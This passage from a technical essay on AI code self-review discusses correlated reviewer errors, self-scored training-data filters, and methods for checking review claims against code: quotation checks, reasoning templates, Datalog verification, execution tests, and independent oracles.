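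The two models also tended to miss the same errors. If their successes had been independent, the expected share found by at least one of them would have been

r<sub>A</sub> + r<sub>B</sub> − r<sub>A</sub>r<sub>B</sub> = 0.373 + 0.427 − (0.373 × 0.427) ≈ 0.641

Together, the two models actually caught 56.7% of the 150 errors, and both missed the other 65. Some errors are hard for any reviewer, so this overlap doesn't prove that the models share particular misconceptions. But it does make two approvals weaker evidence than they would be from independent reviewers. *Articulate but Wrong* similarly found that models tended to fail on the same snippets when writing code.

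For code alone, the advantage of using another model disappeared. Claude in a fresh session had an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the original request and 29.8% without it. GPT-5.4 with the request found slightly more of the planted errors in code (40.0% against 36.7%), but a smaller share of its findings matched a planted error (35.6% against 46.9%). Song used only ten programs and didn't test whether these differences were significant. For documents, GPT-5.4 did better, with an F1 of 42.1% against 24.5% for Claude. Quoting the overall figures as evidence about code review would therefore overstate the case for a second model.

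A second model can also make mistakes that the model that wrote the code wouldn't. Song attributed 187 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms to gaps in their knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool connected with Claude didn't exist. The classification relied on keywords and nobody checked it by hand, but it is plausible that an older or differently trained reviewer would reject correct code because it uses a library missing from the reviewer's training data.

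Models differ in knowledge, style and general ability, so Song's experiment can't show which cause of leniency a second model removes. To separate the causes, each model would have to write code with unintentional mistakes and review both its own code and the other models' code, in fresh and old sessions.

### Self-review as a filter for training data

Developers can also use a model's judgement of its own code to select training data for its next version. A small bias in that judgement could then grow over successive rounds, because the model trained on the approved code also does the next round of reviewing.

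Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested this with four small code models of 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. (The first author, Xinyuan Song, isn't the Song of the fresh-session experiments.) In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection. One filter accepted everything, one accepted only programs that Python could compile, and one relied on the model's own judgement. For a program c written for a task, the self-score was

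S(c) = log P("good" | task, c) − log P("bad" | task, c)

One filter kept the quarter of programs that the model scored highest. Scoring a program is much simpler than writing a review, because the model only has to give one word a higher probability than another. Another filter kept the quarter with the lowest perplexity, which in effect selects code that is familiar to the model.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests. Each score is the share of attempts that pass.

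| | Selected programs that run | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | – | 37.2% | 58.2% |
| After five rounds, no filter | 33.4% | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| After five rounds, compile check | 89.8% | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| After five rounds, self-score | 32.0% | 12.2% | 7.1% |

By the fifth round, programs that the model had rated highly were no more likely to run than unselected ones. The compile check raised the share that ran to 89.8%. That figure appears to include programs that stop because a library is missing, as the same kind of figure does in a more detailed breakdown of a similar comparison. In that breakdown, only 4.0% of the unfiltered programs and 11.4% of those from the compile-check condition ran without any error.

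Song and colleagues explain how such a filter can stop working. Let p(c) be the probability that the model writes program c for a given task, and r(c) the probability that the review accepts it. The accepted programs then follow the distribution

q(c) = p(c) r(c) / Z, where Z = Σ p(c) r(c)

If the review has the same probability κ of accepting every program the model is likely to write, then Z is also κ, and q(c) = p(c). The filter then has no effect on what the model learns, whether κ is 0.1 or 0.9.

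For example, suppose that 60% of a model's programs are correct. If the review accepts 90% of the correct programs and 30% of the faulty ones, then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.12), or about 82%, of the accepted programs are correct. If the review accepts 90% of both kinds, the share stays at 60%. The same applies to a developer who merges only the changes that a model approves in self-review. A high approval rate is harmless if the code is good, but approval doesn't help the developer tell correct code from faulty code if the model approves both equally often.

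After five rounds, filtering by self-score gave the highest HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, including Qwen2.5-Coder, and the compile check was best only for Code Llama. For Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP+, however, the self-score did worse than no filter. With every filter, every model finished below its starting score on both sets of tasks, so an outside check didn't prevent the decline either. A compile check can reject a program that Python can't read, but it would accept `withdraw` with or without its check on the balance.

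## Procedures that tie each claim to the code

A developer who doesn't trust a model's verdict can still demand evidence for each claim in its review. The table lists four ways to do this and what each can establish about the claim that `read_row` rejects negative indexes.

| Procedure | What a successful result establishes |
|---|---|
| Exact quotation | The line that the review cites is in the file. |
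| Structured reasoning | The model has written out how it got from the code to the claim. |
| Mechanical verification | The claim follows from facts that the model listed. |
| Execution | The function rejects the particular index in the test. |

### Exact quotation

The cheapest procedure requires the review to quote the line that performs each check, so that a program can look for it:

1. The model lists every check that it claims the code contains and copies the line that performs it, with the line number.
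2. The program reads that line from the version of the file under review.
3. The program removes comments, docstrings and extra spaces from both texts and compares them.
4. The program rejects the claim if the quotation is missing, empty or different.

Without step 3, a comment such as `# name is already sanitised` would count as evidence of a check. Here is the result for four invented claims about `read_row`:

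| Claim | Line the model quotes | Program's result | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function sanitises the file name. | `name = os.path.basename(name)` | Rejected | No |
| The function sanitises the file name. | `with open(os.path.join(folder, name)) as f:` | Accepted | No |
| The function rejects indexes that are too large. | `if index >= len(rows):` | Accepted | Yes |
| The function rejects negative indexes. | `if index >= len(rows):` | Accepted | No |

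The program catches the invented sanitiser if the model quotes a line that isn't in the code or doesn't quote one at all. If the model quotes the `open` line instead, the program accepts the claim, but a developer can easily see that this line removes nothing from the name. The claim about negative indexes is harder to catch because the quoted line is a real bounds test, and the developer has to think of −1 to notice the problem.

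*Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* gives a real example of this mistake. A C function returns `x[index]` if `index < len`. A model said that this test prevents out-of-bounds access, but a negative index passes it. In another run, the model pointed out that the index could be negative. The quotation check would have accepted the line in both runs.

The procedure also accepts checks that run too late or never run, and it can't test a false claim that a check is missing, because there is no line to quote. It would wrongly reject a true claim about a check in a framework unless the model can quote from other files. It adds only a few lines of output and a text comparison.

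He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, use a similar check, which confirms that a cited file and line exist. They say this doesn't show that the model has interpreted the line correctly. They tested the check only as part of a larger system, and not on self-review, so their results don't show how many false claims a quotation check alone would catch. Having to find a line might also lead a model to notice that there isn't one, but this is uncertain, since printing the cited line next to each false note didn't help in Liu and Gao's tests.

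### Structured reasoning

A quotation shows where a check is supposed to be, but not why it would stop a bad value. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, have the model write out that argument in a fixed template. Their main task is to decide whether two patches for the same problem would produce the same test results. The agent can read the whole project but can't run its code, and it has to fill in these parts:

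- premises that state what each patch changes and what the tests check
- for each test, a trace of what happens with each patch
- a test on which the patches differ, or a reason why no such test exists
- a conclusion that follows from the definition of equivalence

In one example, two patches print the last two digits of a year, and one of them calls `format(year, "04d")`. An agent without the template assumed that this was Python's built-in `format`. With the template, the agent searched the file and found another `format` defined there, which expects a date rather than a number, so the patch would stop with an error.

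These are the results for Claude Opus 4.5, with access to the project in every case:

| Task | Without template | With template | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 difficult pairs of patches | 78.2% | 88.8% | 10.1 → 28.2 |
| 200 agent-written patches, each compared with a correct one | 87.0% | 93.0% | 19.7 → 37.8 |
| 15 questions about code | 78.3% | 87.0% | 10.8 → 19.7 |

The percentages for the difficult pairs are consistent with a set of 100 equivalent and 70 non-equivalent pairs. If so, the template gave 15 more correct answers on the equivalent pairs (78 to 93) but only 3 more on the non-equivalent pairs (55 to 58). The d-prime, which measures how well the model tells the two kinds apart, rises from about 1.6 to 2.4. But the template only slightly reduced how often the model overlooked a difference between patches, which is the error most like overlooking a missing check.

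The gains also depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved by 7 points on the agent-written patches but by less than 1 point on the questions. When it searched for the faulty lines in 90 Java bugs, its top five guesses covered the whole fault slightly less often with the template (30.0%) than without it (31.1%).

Ugare and Chandra's error analysis found that, with this format, the agent sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, guessed from a function's name when the source wasn't available, or noticed a difference and wrongly dismissed it. This contradicts their statement that the agent "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims". The model itself writes the premises and traces that the template requires as evidence, and no program compares them with the code. A model could write "P1: the function sanitises the file name" when the function doesn't, and then reason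 correctly from that false premise.

In one of the errors, the agent had to determine whether a function needed the check `if not build_directory`. It traced five functions, found that the directory could be empty, and concluded that the check was necessary. It missed that later code already handled an empty directory. The agent had in effect wrongly claimed that this handling was absent, and the long trace made its answer look well supported.

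One part of the template for questions might help with missing checks. The model has to state what evidence would exist if the opposite answer were true, search for it and record what it found. For the claim about negative indexes, the model would look for a way to reach the last line of `read_row` with −1.

An independent test of the template was less favourable. He and colleagues had four models predict whether a patch would pass its tests, this time without a correct patch for comparison. The template changed the F1 for rejecting bad patches by less than 0.02 for every model on one set of patches, and by between −0.05 and +0.04 on another. These results aren't conclusive, because the template and the plain agent each had only one run per model, and He and colleagues were comparing both with a system of their own. Neither study was designed to test self-review; the models judged patches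 collected from various coding agents.

### Mechanical verification

Software can take over part of the judgement if it receives the model's claims in a form it can process. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (September 2025), an agent first answers a question about code in ordinary prose. A language model then translates the explanation into Datalog, a language for facts and rules, and a program works out what follows from them. The explanation is correct if both of these implications hold:

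code ⇒ claims

claims ⇒ conclusion

The system verifies only that the claims imply the conclusion. The paper leaves the comparison of the claims with the code to future work, and a false presence claim would go wrong at exactly that point. Suppose a review of `read_row` became these three lines of Datalog, invented and simplified here:

```
safe(x) :- sanitised(x, i), opened(x, j), i < j.
sanitised("name", 3).
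opened("name", 4).
```

The first line is a rule that a value is safe if the code sanitises it on a line before the one that opens it. The other two lines are facts from the review. The program correctly derives from these that `name` is safe, but line 3 of the file is `def read_row(folder, name, index):`, which sanitises nothing.

The researchers tested the system on 20 bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. The agent explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The system confirmed 18 of those 88 after one translation into Datalog, and 36 when it combined the facts from five translations. The 36 covered 13 of the 20 bugs. Most failures occurred because the translation left out facts from the explanation. The system confirmed none of the 12 invalid explanations, but 12 is a small sample, and another tool had already established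 that each bug was real.

They also asked an agent whether 20 pairs of programs were equivalent. The agent was wrong about eight pairs, and the system caught six of those errors. In one of them, the agent assumed that `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()` always give opposite answers. The system treats functions with different names as different, so it rejected the claim without checking what either function did. Similar strictness made it reject three of the agent's 12 correct answers, including one about a `switch` statement that a programmer had rewritten as a chain of `if` statements.

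This procedure requires several additional model calls, and someone has to design a vocabulary of facts and rules for each type of question. VERA, the system for auditing explanations of memory errors, compares some of its records with the source, but apparently not the conditions that a check would test.

He and colleagues (October 2026) verify the record that an agent builds up while it works. The model proposes entries, and the surrounding harness decides whether to accept them and gives each part of the record one of four grades:

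- open: the model hasn't filled it in
- filled: the model has written something but cited no source
- cited: the file and line that the model cites exist
- witnessed: the harness ran a program and observed the claimed result

The harness also rejects verdicts that don't fit the record. For example, the model can't approve a patch after recording that a test would fail, or give any verdict while a required analysis is missing. Before approving a patch, it must account for the tests it didn't trace. Anyone can later recompute the decision from the saved record without the model, but the result will still depend on any cited lines the model misread.

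On 128 patches, half of them bad, this system raised GLM-5's accuracy from 54.7% with a plain agent to 63.0%, and its F1 for rejecting bad patches from 0.256 to 0.543. The accuracy of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, rose only from 69.5% to 70.8%, and He and colleagues don't claim an effect for it. On a harder set of 200 patches, GLM-5 went from 48.5% to 50.7%, which is no better than guessing. A record can therefore meet every requirement and still support a wrong verdict.

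The extra duties before approval may account for much of GLM-5's gain. A version with a redesigned template and a check on the verdict, but without those duties, reached an F1 of only 0.383. The full version also changed how the agent stored tool output, so the duties may not explain the whole difference. The system costs more per patch than a plain agent. The reviewing model didn't write these patches either.

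### Execution

A claim that the code contains a check is also a prediction about what happens when someone supplies a bad value. This test, written for the Python tool pytest, supplies the value that the supposed check on negative indexes should reject:

```python
import pytest

def test_rejects_negative_index(tmp_path):
    (tmp_path / "rows.txt").write_text("a\nb\nc\n")
    with pytest.raises(IndexError, match="no such row"):
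        read_row(tmp_path, "rows.txt", -1)
```

The test creates a file with three rows, calls `read_row` for row −1 and checks that the function raises its own error. The function returns "c" instead, so the test fails and the claim is false.

With −4 as the input instead of −1, Python itself raises an `IndexError`, because a list of three rows has no fourth row from the end. A test that accepted any `IndexError` would then pass even if the function had no check of its own. The test therefore requires the message "no such row", which only the function's check produces.

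The developer can also apply the deletion test to a passing test by deleting the line that supposedly performs the check and running the test again. If the test still passes, something else stopped the bad value.

For the claim about the sanitiser, the test would put `passwords.txt` in the folder's parent directory, request `../passwords.txt`, and check that the function doesn't return a row from it. In both cases, a failed test refutes the claim, but a passed test supports it only for the input tested.

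A study by He and colleagues tested a large-scale version of this idea. Conventional analysers listed 475 places in Java projects where a program might use a null reference, typically because it lacks a check. For each one, GLM-5 had to write a program that triggered the crash at that exact line, and the harness had to detect it. The system succeeded for 293 of them (61.7%), compared with 253 (53.3%) for an agent with the same model and an ordinary command line. Across this task and a similar one on unreleased resources, the system averaged 15.9 runs and $3.66 per warning, compared with 24.5 runs and $8.83 for the ordinary agent.

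The analysers' warnings don't come with correct answers, so the researchers also used 142 pairs of small programs, each with a faulty and a fixed version. The system reproduced the crash in all 142 faulty versions and in none of the fixed ones. The model submitted attempts for 138 of the fixed versions, and the harness rejected every one. A language model asked to judge those attempts might well have accepted some.

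If a model can't make the code crash, the check may still be missing, because the model may not have found the right input. Even when the model does cause a crash, a real user may not be able to supply that input. Running the code also requires a working copy of the project and a safe place to run it, which can be expensive. Ugare and Chandra give this expense as their main reason for having models judge patches without running them.

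### Tests written by the code's author

In self-review, the model that wrote the code may also write the tests. If it never thought of negative indexes, it probably won't test them. If it believes that −1 should return the last row, it may write this test:

```python
assert read_row(folder, "rows.txt", -1) == "c"
```

Ghanem (2026) argues for an independent oracle in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* because tests from the same source as the code confirm that the program does what the model expected, which may not be what its users need. Such a test can pass while treating a mistake as expected behaviour.

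Ghanem also proposes a way to measure the problem. Let b(x) be the probability that the author makes a certain kind of mistake in situation x, and t(x) the probability that the tester misses it. The probability that a mistake gets past both is

P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here E is the average over situations, and Cov, the covariance, is positive if the author and the tester tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose a model forgets a check in 10% of functions, and its tests miss 20% of the missing checks in other people's code. If the two failures were unrelated, 2% of functions would end up with an undetected missing check. If its tests instead miss 60% of the checks it forgot itself, the figure rises to 6%. The ratio of these two percentages, 3 in this example, measures how much the tester shares the author's blind spots. A ratio of 1 would mean that the tests find the model's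 own mistakes as well as they find anyone else's.

Ghanem doesn't report this ratio for any model, and only hypothesizes that a model's coding, reviewing and testing fail together. The supporting evidence is indirect. For instance, Ghanem cites a study by Ron and others in which 48 programs written by coding agents often failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous.

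A conventional analyser or a proof can also serve as an independent oracle because it doesn't share a language model's tendencies, but it covers only the properties that someone has specified. No tool can decide whether `read_row` should reject −1 or return the last row, since that depends on what the function is for. A developer who has settled this can ask another model to write tests from the requirement without showing it the code. Song's results suggest that the second model would still miss some of the same errors as the first.

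In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a program, write tests for it, run them with a tool and revise the program based on the results, all in one conversation. During training, the researchers had a correct solution to each problem. They ran only the tests that agreed with this solution, and rewarded the model for the share of its tests that did. After training, the system has no such solution, so it assumes that every test is right.

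This approach worked fairly well. The share of the model's tests that were correct rose from about 50% to nearly 90% during training. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the trained model solved 36.9% with its first program and 42.4% after up to 19 rounds of testing and revision. A model trained to answer in one attempt, without tools, solved 36.5%. Only 0.18% of the trained model's correct programs became wrong during revision, so bad tests rarely caused it to end with a wrong program after writing a correct one.

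The study doesn't include a version that revises its programs equally often without testing them, so part of the 5.5-point gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the tests. The 90% measures only whether the expected results are right, so the earlier test that withdraws 30 from a balance of 100 would count as correct even though it can't reveal the missing check. The training partly compensates for this by also rewarding tests that lead to a better program in the next round.

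These results are limited evidence about missing checks because the training problems, like those in LiveCodeBench, came from programming competitions. Such problems normally guarantee that the input stays within stated limits, so a program can solve them without checking for invalid values.
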